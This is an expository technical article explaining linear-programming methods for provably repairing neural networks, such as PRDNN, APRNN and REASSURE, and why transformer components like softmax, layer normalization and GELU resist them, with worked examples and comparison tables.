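# Why linear-programming repair of neural networks breaks on softmax attention, layer normalization and GELU

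## Provable repair and the parts of a transformer

Provable repair means changing a trained neural network so that a mathematical proof guarantees it meets a stated requirement. A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a sequence of layers to produce an output, and training sets the numbers inside those layers, called weights or parameters. When a trained network gives a wrong answer, a repair algorithm searches for new weights that give the right one. The fastest algorithms write this search as a linear program, an optimization problem that computers solve efficiently, and they suit networks built from functions whose graphs are made of straight pieces. Transformers, the design behind current language models and many image classifiers, use softmax attention, layer normalization and a function called GELU, none of which is made of straight pieces.

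### One wrong answer

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses a picture of a fox squirrel to introduce the problem. SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, labelled the squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence. The network was 93.6% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but 18% accurate on a collection of natural images that tend to fool classifiers.

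Retraining on the old data plus the failures takes days or weeks, and the old data may be private or lost. Fine-tuning takes less computation because it continues training on only a small set of failures. But each training step adjusts the weights in a direction that lowers the average error, so the squirrel may still come out as a sea lion, and answers that used to be right may go wrong. A failed attempt doesn't show that the network can't be repaired, since a different learning rate might have worked. Correcting all the listed failures may also not protect the network against new ones. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired text classifiers that attackers had fooled with small changes of wording. Fine-tuning a full layer corrected every example in the repair set but did worst on new attacks of all the methods they compared. Model-editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT, which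 make targeted changes to a language model's weights, also provide no formal guarantee.

When the failures form a finite list, anyone can check a repair by running the network on each listed input. Nawas, Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, therefore count fine-tuning as provable repair if it continues until the network gets every listed input right, though it may never stop. This check is impossible when the requirement covers infinitely many inputs.

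### The formal problem

Write $N(x;\theta)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, define the task as finding new weights $\theta'$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta'} \|\theta'-\theta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad N(x;\theta')\in Q \ \text{ for every } x\in P.$$

Both $P$ and $Q$ are polytopes, which are sets defined by linear inequalities. The set $Q$ holds the acceptable outputs. A classifier outputs a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The requirement that it predict "fox squirrel" is therefore a set of linear inequalities, each requiring the fox squirrel's score to exceed that of one other class. Equivalently, the logit gap, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, must be positive. The norm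 $\|\theta'-\theta\|$ measures the size of the change, usually as the sum of the absolute changes to the weights or as the largest single absolute change.

In pointwise repair, a finite list of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ replaces $P$, and each input has its own acceptable set $Q_i$. In region repair, which the papers often call polytope repair, the guarantee covers every point of $P$. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of a network that reads handwritten digits with 96.5% accuracy, but with only 20% accuracy when fog covers the images. The straight line from a clear image to its foggy version contains every intermediate amount of fog, and a region repair can cover the whole line. Another common requirement is local robustness, which means that the predicted class must stay the same for every input within a given distance of a chosen one. Fairness can take the same form. Ma, Xuan and colleagues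 (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, require the same decision for all applicants who differ in attributes such as gender or age and at most slightly in other attributes.

A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding numbers that minimize a weighted sum while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. Choosing the cheapest basket of food that supplies enough protein and iron is an LP in which the quantities are unknown and the prices and nutrient contents are fixed. Algorithms solve LPs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An LP can multiply unknowns by known constants and add the results, but it cannot multiply two unknowns together or take the exponential of one.

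In repair, the unknowns are the new weights, and the exact problem is not linear in them. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that editing the weights of several layers multiplies unknowns by unknowns. The usual activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged, adds an either-or choice for every neuron. Even when edits are confined to one layer of a ReLU network, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The LP methods instead solve a stricter linear problem, chosen so that each of its solutions also solves the original one.

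Repair is much harder when the property must hold for every $x$ in $P$. A single listed input is a known constant and adds only a handful of constraints on the weights, but a region adds constraints for infinitely many inputs. If the network were linear in $x$, checking the corners of $P$ would be enough, because every other point is a weighted average of corners, its output is the same average of their outputs, and $Q$ contains all averages of its own points. Real networks are not linear, so correct outputs at the corners don't guarantee correct outputs between them. There can also be too many corners to list. A box around a 28-by-28-pixel image, in which each pixel may vary a little, has $2^{784}$ of them.

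Whether a method repairs points or regions determines which networks it can handle. Sotoudeh and Thakur's pointwise algorithm accepts any activation function, though it converts the network into a modified architecture. Their region algorithm needs piecewise-linear activation functions. A function is piecewise linear if its inputs can be divided into a finite number of polytopes and it is linear on each one. (Strictly, the word is "affine", since a constant may be added, but the repair literature uses the two interchangeably.) ReLU has two pieces, and a network made only of piecewise-linear parts is itself piecewise linear.

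### Judging a repair

A repair method is sound if every network it returns meets the requirement. It is complete if it finds a repair whenever one exists. Few methods are both. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) stated theorems that a tool called REASSURE is sound and complete, but Tao and Thakur report that later work showed it to be neither. Nawas and colleagues claim only soundness for their method, which may fail to find a repair.

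A sound method can still be conservative: it may reject networks that are in fact fine, or change them more than necessary, because it reasons with loose bounds. Ma and colleagues give a small example. Two inputs, $x_1$ between 0 and 8 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, feed two neurons,

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+6x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-6x_2),$$

and the output is $y=1-0.1h_1-0.1h_2$. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. Either one can reach 14, so $y$ cannot fall below −1.8. That bound is correct but loose, because $h_1$ reaches 14 only when $x_2=1$ and $h_2$ only when $x_2=-1$. The true minimum is −0.6. Given the requirement $y\geq-1$, a method that relied on the interval would set about repairing a network that needed no repair.

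Two further measures concern inputs outside the guarantee. Drawdown is the accuracy lost on inputs $D$ that represent what the network already knew, and generalization is the accuracy gained on inputs $G$ that resemble the repaired ones:

$$\text{drawdown}=\mathrm{acc}(N,D)-\mathrm{acc}(N',D),\qquad \text{generalization}=\mathrm{acc}(N',G)-\mathrm{acc}(N,G).$$

Here $N'$ is the repaired network. Tao, Nawas and colleagues illustrate both with digits. After a repair that corrects a foggy 7, the network should still recognize a clear 2, and ideally it should now recognize a foggy 9. Experimenters measure these two quantities on test data, and the proof does not cover them. Keeping $\|\theta'-\theta\|$ small is an indirect way to limit drawdown, since a network whose weights have barely changed usually behaves much as before.

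### Inside a transformer block

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each with $d$ entries. In a language model, each vector stands for a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the same design to images by treating each image as a sequence of patches. The network is a stack of near-identical blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The formulas below follow *Transformers* (2024), a chapter of course notes on the theory of neural networks, except that the notes use ReLU where many real models use GELU.

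Attention moves information between positions. Three weight matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i=W_Qx_i,\qquad k_i=W_Kx_i,\qquad v_i=W_Vx_i.$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output $a_i$ is the weighted average of the values:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m\exp(s_{im})},\qquad a_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j,$$

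where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. With two positions and scores of 0 and 1.1, for instance, the attention weights are about 0.25 and 0.75. Real models run several such computations, called heads, side by side and combine the results.

The feed-forward layer then treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually one that makes it four times as long, applies an activation function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length:

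$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2,\qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below $z$. GELU looks like ReLU with the corner smoothed away. It maps 1 to about 0.84 and −1 to about −0.16, while ReLU maps them to 1 and 0.

Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range. For a vector $x$ with mean $\bar x$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}(x)$, both taken over its own entries, it computes

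$$\mathrm{norm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\varepsilon}}+\beta.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero.

Residual connections tie the block together by adding each layer's input back to its output. Designs differ in where they put the normalization. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, normalized after each addition, an arrangement now called post-norm. Pre-norm models normalize the input to each layer instead. Writing $X$ for the whole sequence, $H$ for the intermediate result and $Y$ for the block's output:

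- Post-norm: $H=\mathrm{norm}(X+\mathrm{Att}(X))$, then $Y=\mathrm{norm}(H+\mathrm{FFN}(H))$.
- Pre-norm: $H=X+\mathrm{Att}(\mathrm{norm}(X))$, then $Y=H+\mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{norm}(H))$.

Everything in a post-norm block passes through the normalization, whereas the running sum in a pre-norm block bypasses it. A pre-norm model applies one last normalization after the final block.

The classification head comes after all the blocks. In a Vision Transformer, the last block returns a vector called the class token, and one or more final layers turn it into scores. The text classifiers that Hsu and colleagues repaired have an extra dense layer and an activation function before the last matrix. A language model's head is a matrix $W$ with a row for every token in the vocabulary, and its scores are $Wh$, where $h$ is the final vector at the current position. As Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point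 out in *FORGE*, the logit gap is then exactly linear in $W$, which makes the head convenient to edit.

### Newer designs

Many current language models have replaced two of these parts. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, describes SwiGLU as having taken over from activation functions like GELU. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), the step from a GPT-style model to one in the style of Llama, Meta's family of open models, swaps the GELU layer for SwiGLU and layer normalization for RMSNorm. RMSNorm skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. SwiGLU computes two linear projections $a$ and $b$ of the same input and multiplies them after bending one. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) gives the formula as used in the model DeepSeek-R1:

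$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(a,b)=\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\odot b,\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Neither change makes a network easier to repair with an LP. RMSNorm keeps the division, and SwiGLU adds a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. Some recent models also normalize in more places. OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, *OPEN-1B*, 2026), applies RMSNorm to the queries, keys and token embeddings, as well as before each layer.

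Much of the work on provable transformer repair concerns the older design, with experiments on Vision Transformers and on BERT, a text model from 2018. Exceptions include *FORGE*, which covers five open language models, and *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025), which reports tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3, though its guarantees concern the network's gradients at listed inputs.

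### Linear, piecewise linear or neither

With the weights held fixed, the operations sort as follows.

| Operation | As a function of its input | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | Linear | Multiplication by a fixed matrix |
| Query–key score | Neither | Product of two input-dependent vectors |
| Softmax | Neither | Exponentials and a division |
| Weighted average of values | Neither | Attention weights and values both vary |
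| Residual connection | Linear | Addition |
| Layer normalization, RMSNorm | Neither | Division by a quantity computed from the input |
| Feed-forward matrices | Linear | Multiplication by a fixed matrix |
| ReLU | Piecewise linear | Two straight pieces |
| GELU | Neither | Curved |
| SwiGLU | Neither | Curved, and a product |
| Final matrix of the head | Linear | Multiplication by a fixed matrix |

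The entries marked "linear" hold only if the weights stay fixed. If a repair changes the matrices of two successive layers, the second layer's inputs depend on the first layer's unknown weights, and the second layer multiplies those inputs by unknown weights of its own. This produces a bilinear term, a product of two quantities that both vary, which an LP cannot express even in a network with no attention, normalization or GELU.

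## How linear programming repairs a piecewise-linear network

The smallest network with two layers of weights is $y=v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$. When $wx$ is positive, the output is $vwx$. If a repair may change both $v$ and $w$, the output contains the product of two unknowns, so the search for new weights is not an LP. If it may change only $w$, the output is linear in $w$, because $vx$ is a known number. The LP methods therefore edit one layer's weights at a time. The layers before the edited one, called the frozen prefix, turn each listed input into known numbers, which the unknown weights multiply. The layers after it multiply the results by known weights.

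Tao and colleagues noticed that a repair can also change the biases of all later layers, the constants that those layers add after multiplying, because only known weights multiply these biases. This extra freedom improved their repairs in practice.

Editing only one layer still leaves an obstacle, because changing the weights can switch a ReLU between on, where it passes its input through, and off, where it returns zero.

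### A repair worked by hand

Tao and colleagues explain their method on a network with one input, three hidden neurons and one output:

$$y=0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x)-0.5.$$

The hidden weights are (−1, 1, 0.5). The output is 0.25 at $x=-1.5$ and −0.25 at $x=-0.5$, and both values must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The unknowns are the hidden weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$, the hidden biases $b_1,b_2,b_3$ and the output bias $c$. The output weights 0.5, −0.5 and 1 stay fixed.

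At $x=-1.5$ the three ReLUs receive 1.5, −3.5 and −0.75, so only the first neuron is on. At $x=-0.5$ they receive 0.5, −2.5 and −0.25, and again only the first is on. This record of which neurons are on is the activation pattern. To keep it unchanged, the LP includes three inequalities for each input. Those for $x=-1.5$ are

$$-1.5w_1+b_1\ge 0,\qquad -1.5w_2+b_2<0,\qquad -1.5w_3+b_3<0.$$

As long as the new weights satisfy them, and the matching three for $x=-0.5$, the outputs are exactly

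$$y(-1.5)=-0.75w_1+0.5b_1+c,\qquad y(-0.5)=-0.25w_1+0.5b_1+c.$$

Both expressions are linear in the unknowns. Requiring each to lie between −0.1 and 0.1 adds four more linear inequalities and completes the LP.

This problem is small enough to solve by hand. The two outputs differ by $0.5|w_1|$, and the requirement allows a difference of at most 0.2, so $w_1$ must rise from −1 to at least −0.4. With $w_1=-0.4$, the outputs are $0.3+c$ and $0.1+c$, and raising $c$ from −0.5 to −0.2 brings them to 0.1 and −0.1. Tao and colleagues' solver returned the same network. If the output bias $c$ had been fixed, $b_1$ would have had to rise by 0.6 to have the same effect as raising $c$ by 0.3.

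### Why the pattern has to be fixed

Without the inequalities that fix the pattern, each of the three neurons could be on or off at each of the two inputs, which makes 64 combinations. Each combination has its own LP, and the smallest repair overall is the smallest one found by any of the 64 LPs. A network with 200 hidden neurons and 50 listed inputs has $2^{10{,}000}$ combinations. Many of them are impossible, but because single-layer repair is NP-hard, no known algorithm avoids such a search in every case.

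*Minimal modifications of deep neural networks using verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) uses a verifier, a program that proves or refutes statements about a network's outputs, to search for the smallest change of weights that repairs the network. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the search to changes in several layers. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that Goldberger and colleagues' method could repair only three inputs of ACAS Xu, a small network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, even after running for a few days. Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear-programming method handled more than 150,000 points on the same network in under thirty seconds. The two methods solve slightly different problems, however, because only Goldberger and colleagues kept the network's architecture.

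Even the smallest weight change that repairs a network can also greatly reduce its accuracy. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, by Fu and Li, examined digit classifiers from which Goldberger and colleagues had removed watermarks. Watermarks are inputs with deliberately odd labels that let an owner recognize a stolen network. Removing one watermark cut test accuracy from 96.8% to 87.5%, and removing 25 cut it to 6.7%.

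Once the activation pattern is fixed, a single LP replaces the search, but that LP cannot find any repair that requires a different pattern.

### Two channels

Sotoudeh and Thakur traced the difficulty to the fact that each weight in a ReLU network has two effects. For inputs between 0 and 2, their example network computes

$$y=-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The graph slopes down to −1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. Replacing $x-1$ with $2x-1$ turns the flat part into the rising line $y=x-1$ and moves the bend from $x=1$ to $x=0.5$, so one weight controls both the slope of a piece and where it begins.

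Their tool, PRDNN, separates these effects by running two copies of the network, called the activation channel and the value channel. The activation channel always keeps the original weights and only determines which neurons are on. The value channel produces the output. A neuron in the value channel is on exactly when its counterpart in the activation channel is on, regardless of its own input. Before the repair, the two channels have the same weights, so this decoupled network computes the same function as the original. The repair then edits one layer of the value channel.

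Because the activation channel never changes, the pattern at each listed input is fixed without any extra inequalities. If $\Delta$ is the list of changes to the edited layer, the output is

$$N'(x;\Delta)=N(x)+J_x\Delta,$$

where the Jacobian $J_x$ is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the layer's weights. In an ordinary network this formula is an approximation that holds for small changes. In the decoupled network it is exact for changes of any size.

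In the example, $N(0.5)=-0.5$ and $N(1.5)=-1$. Suppose the output at 0.5 must lie between −1 and −0.8, and the output at 1.5 between −0.2 and 0. Let $\Delta_a$ be the change to the weight in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\Delta_b$ the change to the weight in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, and $\Delta_c$ the change to the constant −1 there. Then

$$N'(0.5)=-0.5-0.5\Delta_a,\qquad N'(1.5)=-1-1.5\Delta_a+1.5\Delta_b+\Delta_c.$$

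The solution with the smallest total change is $\Delta_a=0.6$, $\Delta_b\approx1.13$ and $\Delta_c=0$, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

For a chosen layer, solving the LP either yields the smallest repair of the decoupled network or proves that none exists. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this on each of ten layers of SqueezeNet, using 752 photographs from the collection that tends to fool classifiers. Seven layers had a repair, two provably had none, and the solver ran out of time on one. Drawdown ranged from 5.3% to 58.8% depending on the layer repaired, and was generally lower for later layers. Fine-tuning on the same photographs gave a drawdown of between 13.4% and 15.4%.

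Fu and Li object that decoupling makes the repaired network discontinuous, and the small example shows this. After the repair, the outputs for both listed inputs are correct, but the output jumps from −1.6 just to the left of $x=1$ to about −0.47 just to the right. An ordinary ReLU network cannot jump like this because it is continuous.

### Curved functions and attention in the value channel

PRDNN's pointwise repair does not need ReLU. For a differentiable function $f$, the value channel uses the tangent to $f$ at the point $v_0$ that the activation channel has computed:

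$$\mathrm{Linearize}[f,v_0](v)=f(v_0)+Df(v_0)\,(v-v_0),$$

where $Df(v_0)$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at $v_0$. For ReLU the tangent is either the line $y=v$ or the line $y=0$, which reproduces the on-off rule. For a curved function such as tanh or GELU, it is a sloping line that differs from input to input. Either way, the value channel consists of linear steps with known coefficients, and the output remains linear in the edited layer's weights.

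Nothing in this definition excludes softmax. The function $f$ may take a vector to a vector, and softmax is differentiable everywhere, with derivatives $\partial\alpha_j/\partial s_j=\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$ and $\partial\alpha_j/\partial s_k=-\alpha_j\alpha_k$ for $k\ne j$. A whole attention layer fits as well. If $f$ takes all the queries, keys and values of a sequence and returns the attention outputs, it is a differentiable function of one long vector. Sotoudeh and Thakur let $f$ have as many outputs as inputs only to simplify the presentation. The tangent also removes the product of query and key, since near the original vectors $q_0$ and $k_0$ it replaces $q\cdot k$ with

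$$q_0\cdot k+q\cdot k_0-q_0\cdot k_0,$$

which is linear in $q$ and $k$ together. Layer normalization is differentiable too, thanks to the constant $\varepsilon$. In principle, then, an LP can repair the query, key and value matrices of a transformer on a finite list of inputs, with an exact guarantee.

However, the guarantee would apply to the decoupled network, which is no longer a transformer. Take the earlier example of two positions with attention weights of about 0.25 and 0.75. If a repair raises the higher score by 2, softmax moves the larger weight to about 0.96. The tangent moves it to about 1.13 and the other to about −0.13, so the value channel no longer computes a weighted average. The new matrices cannot be copied back into an ordinary transformer without losing the guarantee. Sotoudeh and Thakur also did not test the idea in their experiments, which used two image classifiers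 and ACAS Xu, all without attention. According to Tao and colleagues, the PRDNN software supports only piecewise-linear functions, even though the theory covers more.

### From corners to regions

PRDNN reduces a requirement on a polytope of inputs to requirements on a finite list of points. A piecewise-linear network divides its input space into linear regions, which are polytopes on which the activation pattern is constant and the network is linear. Editing the value channel changes the linear function on each region but not the regions themselves. PRDNN cuts the given polytope along the region boundaries and repairs the network at the vertices of the pieces, which is enough because the network is linear on each piece.

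Suppose the example network's output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. The bend at $x=1$ cuts this interval in two, and the points to repair are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. The point 1 appears twice because the repaired pieces may not meet there, so we must check each piece there separately. The smallest repair lowers the weight in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ by 0.2. The outputs at the four points are then −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7, and the straight lines between them stay within the limits.

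This reduction fails for curved functions because their tangent changes with every input. The decoupled network then has no regions on which it is linear, so checking a finite set of vertices cannot guarantee the repair across a whole region. PRDNN's region repair therefore works only for piecewise-linear networks.

Even in a piecewise-linear network, the number of linear pieces limits which repairs are practical. For a network with $m$ neurons, theory suggests that an $n$-dimensional polytope contains on the order of $m^n$ linear regions, and PRDNN handles only lines and flat two-dimensional slices. One experiment used 100 lines, each running from a clear digit to its foggy version, which produced 16,024 points. Repairing the last layer took 18 seconds and raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 46 percentage points, with a drawdown of 5.9%. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings raised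 accuracy by 60 points, with a drawdown of only 3.2%, but a different learning rate gave a drawdown of 31.4%. Neither fine-tuning run guaranteed anything about the images between the sampled ones.

### Keeping one set of weights

Tao and colleagues wanted the repaired network to keep the original architecture. Like the example worked by hand, their tool, APRNN, writes the activation pattern into the LP as inequalities on the new weights. It does this using what they call a conditional symbolic activation function. This function takes an expression $X$ for the neurons' inputs, written in terms of the unknown weights, and a reference point that selects a linear piece. It returns an expression $Y$ for the neurons' outputs and a condition $\varphi$ on the weights. For ReLU, a neuron whose reference value is zero or more gets $Y=X$ with the condition $X\ge0$, and any other neuron gets $Y=0$ with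 the condition $X<0$.

Any activation function can take part if it has a conditional version with three properties:

- C1: whenever the weights satisfy $\varphi$, the expression $Y$ equals the true output of the activation function.
- C2: if $X$ is linear in the unknowns, then $Y$ and $\varphi$ are linear too.
- C3: if the weights satisfy the conditions for all vertices of a polytope, computed with one shared reference point, then the activation function is linear on the whole polytope.

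C1 ensures that the repair is sound, C2 keeps the problem a linear program, and C3 extends the guarantee from vertices to regions. ReLU satisfies C3 because an average of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative and an average of negative numbers is negative. The activation function need not be piecewise linear everywhere. Hardswish qualifies because it is linear below −3 and above 3, although it is curved in between, whereas GELU has no linear pieces.

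C3 matters because repairing vertices alone is not enough. Tao and colleagues show this by adding a second requirement to their example: for every $x$ from 1.5 to 3, the output must lie between 0 and 0.4. If the LP covers only the endpoints of the two intervals, it returns a network in which $w_1$ has become −0.4, $w_3$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.366 and $c$ is −0.2. The outputs at 1.5 and 3 are 0.35 and 0.4, as required. At $x=2$, however,

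$$N(2)=0.366\times2-0.2=0.532,$$

well above the limit. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, which pulls the output down, switches on at exactly $x=2$. The graph climbs to a peak there and comes back down before it reaches 3. On the interval from −1.5 to −0.5 no neuron switches, so the repaired endpoints did settle everything between them.

APRNN removes the bend before repairing the outputs. A first LP solves for hidden weights and biases that keep the same neurons on across each interval. For the interval from 1.5 to 3, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ has to be off at both ends. The solver changes it to $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75x-2.25)$, which stays at zero until $x=3$, and lowers $w_3$ to about 0.333. The network is now linear on both intervals, which Tao and colleagues call locally linear. A second LP holds these hidden weights constant and changes the output layer's weights from (0.5, −0.5, 1)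 to (0.2, −0.5, 0.6) and its bias to −0.2. The output now rises linearly from 0.1 at $x=1.5$ to 0.4 at $x=3$. Changing both layers introduces no bilinear term because the LPs run one after the other.

APRNN forces the network to be linear inside a region, which is stricter than the requirement itself. A network may bend there and still keep its outputs within the limits. A repair may therefore exist even if the LP has no solution, and choosing other reference points sometimes helps. Tao and colleagues describe three inputs on one linear piece, where the output must be at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3 and at most 0.5 at 3.5. No straight line can meet all three limits, so PRDNN, which keeps the original pieces, finds no repair. APRNN finds one with a reference point that puts 2.5 on a different piece.

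In tests on 100 foggy digits, APRNN reduced existing accuracy less (drawdown) and improved accuracy on new foggy images more (generalization) than PRDNN did. Each classifier's name gives its number of layers and neurons per hidden layer, and each cell lists drawdown, then generalization.

| Network | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 1.28%, 31.53% | 2.13%, 23.34% | 0%, 0% |
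| 9 × 100 | 2.72%, 19.13% | 9.55%, 9.18% | 0%, 0% |
| 9 × 200 | 1.38%, 24.69% | 3.92%, 6.55% | 0%, 0% |

APRNN also repaired ResNet152, an image classifier with 60 million parameters, on 50 photographs it had misclassified. The repair lowered accuracy by 1.33%. PRDNN ran out of memory on the same network. For ACAS Xu, Tao and colleagues divided all the inputs covered by five safety properties into 27,600 small polytopes, and in 102 seconds APRNN produced a network that provably satisfies the properties on all of them.

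APRNN needs a list of the input region's vertices, and the number of vertices in a box doubles with each input that varies. This makes images harder to handle than ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. In a test that let 16 pixels of a digit vary independently, the box had 65,536 vertices and the repair took more than three and a half hours. Letting all 784 pixels vary would produce 2^784 vertices, which is too many to list.

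### Adding a patch instead of editing weights

REASSURE, Fu and Li's tool, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network for each faulty linear region. Each added network combines a linear correction, which a linear program computes, with a support network. The support network equals 1 on the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it, so the correction applies inside the region and almost nowhere else.

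One of their examples requires

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$$

to stay between 0 and 2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Where both neurons are on, $y=3x_1+x_2-1$, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). The correction $0.25-1.25x_1$ brings all four corners of that region within the limits. (Fu and Li give $-0.5x_1-0.5x_2$ instead. It repairs (1, 1) but lowers the output at the corner (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3, which is an error in the illustration and not in the LP, since the LP includes a constraint for that corner.)

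Tao and colleagues dispute the theorems that REASSURE is sound and complete. They describe three situations in which the tool returns a wrong network without warning: two listed inputs in the same linear region have conflicting requirements, two polytopes with different requirements overlap the same region, and two regions with different requirements share a boundary.

The disagreement comes partly from definitions. Fu and Li's soundness theorem concerns a single set of acceptable outputs for all the faulty regions, while every one of these counterexamples involves at least two such sets. Read narrowly, the theorem holds, but a tool that accepts conflicting requirements and returns a wrong answer is not sound in practice. The completeness theorem has a more serious problem, because Fu and Li define pointwise repair so that each input has its own correct output. Three inputs on a line within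 one region can then have target outputs that no linear correction produces, even though a network with an extra bend could produce them.

REASSURE barely changes a network's behavior outside the regions it repairs. When Fu and Li used it to repair 87 faulty regions of a simplified collision-avoidance network, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, whereas a PRDNN repair lowered it to 85.6%. Because REASSURE's changes are so local, its repairs did not generalize at all in Tao and colleagues' tests. Each patch also makes the network larger. After 500 patches, a digit classifier had grown from 150,210 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to classify one image.

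### What a network has to provide

All three tools assume that linear inequalities describe the acceptable outputs. An exact LP repair that keeps the architecture, such as APRNN's, also relies on the following properties of the network.

1. The unknown weights multiply known numbers. On a finite list of inputs, any frozen prefix provides them, however curved its functions are, because running the network gives its exact output.
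2. Every nonlinear function that acts on the edited layer's results has linear pieces, and linear inequalities mark where each piece ends.
3. From the edited layer onwards, quantities that depend on the unknowns are only added together or multiplied by known numbers. The network never multiplies two of them together or divides by one.
4. For a region, the whole network, including the frozen prefix, is linear on the polytope, so that the vertices decide what happens inside it.
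5. The polytope has few enough vertices to list.

PRDNN's pointwise repair does not need the second and third properties, because it replaces the nonlinear functions with tangents, but the repaired network no longer has the original architecture. Its region repair weakens the fourth property, requiring only that the polytope divide into finitely many pieces and that the network be linear on each.

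## GELU has no linear pieces

LP repair requires activation functions made of linear pieces, but GELU, the activation function in BERT and Vision Transformers, is curved. In a pointwise repair, this matters only when the GELU comes after the weights being solved for, as it does when the repair edits the first matrix of a feed-forward layer.

### The shape of the curve

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) compares GELU, defined as $x\,\Phi(x)$, with ReLU. ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1, depending on the input's sign, while GELU multiplies it by $\Phi(x)$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The two functions differ by at most about 0.17.

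Far to the left, GELU is just below zero. It sinks to a minimum of about −0.17 near $x=-0.75$, returns to 0 at $x=0$ and then climbs towards the line $y=x$. It never flattens out completely, since *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that it stays negative for every negative input and only approaches zero. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives its second derivative, which measures how the graph bends:

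$$\mathrm{GELU}''(x)=\varphi(x)\,(2-x^2),$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell-shaped density of the standard normal distribution. Between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$ (about ±1.41) this is positive, so the graph is convex and bends upwards. Outside that range it is concave and bends downwards.

GELU has no straight piece, because its curvature is zero only at the two points $x = \pm\sqrt2$. Apart from those points, it "exhibits curvature at all points", as Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote. They suggested that the curvature may help a network approximate complicated functions. In their tests GELU did slightly better than ReLU, with an error of 7.89% against 8.16% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs.

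Hardswish is curved too, but only between −3 and 3, and Tao and colleagues keep every neuron's input out of that range. For example, if a neuron's reference value is 0.5, the LP requires its new input to be at least 3. GELU has no straight section to which the LP could move a neuron.

### Why APRNN's method has no useful version for GELU

Suppose GELU had a conditional version of the kind APRNN uses, with a linear condition on the weights and a linear expression $Y$ that equals the neuron's output whenever the condition holds. The condition could then allow only one value of the neuron's input. To see why, suppose it allowed two sets of weights that give the neuron different inputs, $p$ and $q$. Because the condition is linear, it would also allow every set of weights on the straight line between them. As the weights move along that line, the neuron's input and $Y$ both change at a constant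 rate. Since $Y$ equals the neuron's output all the way, the graph of GELU would have to be straight between $p$ and $q$, but it is not straight between any two points.

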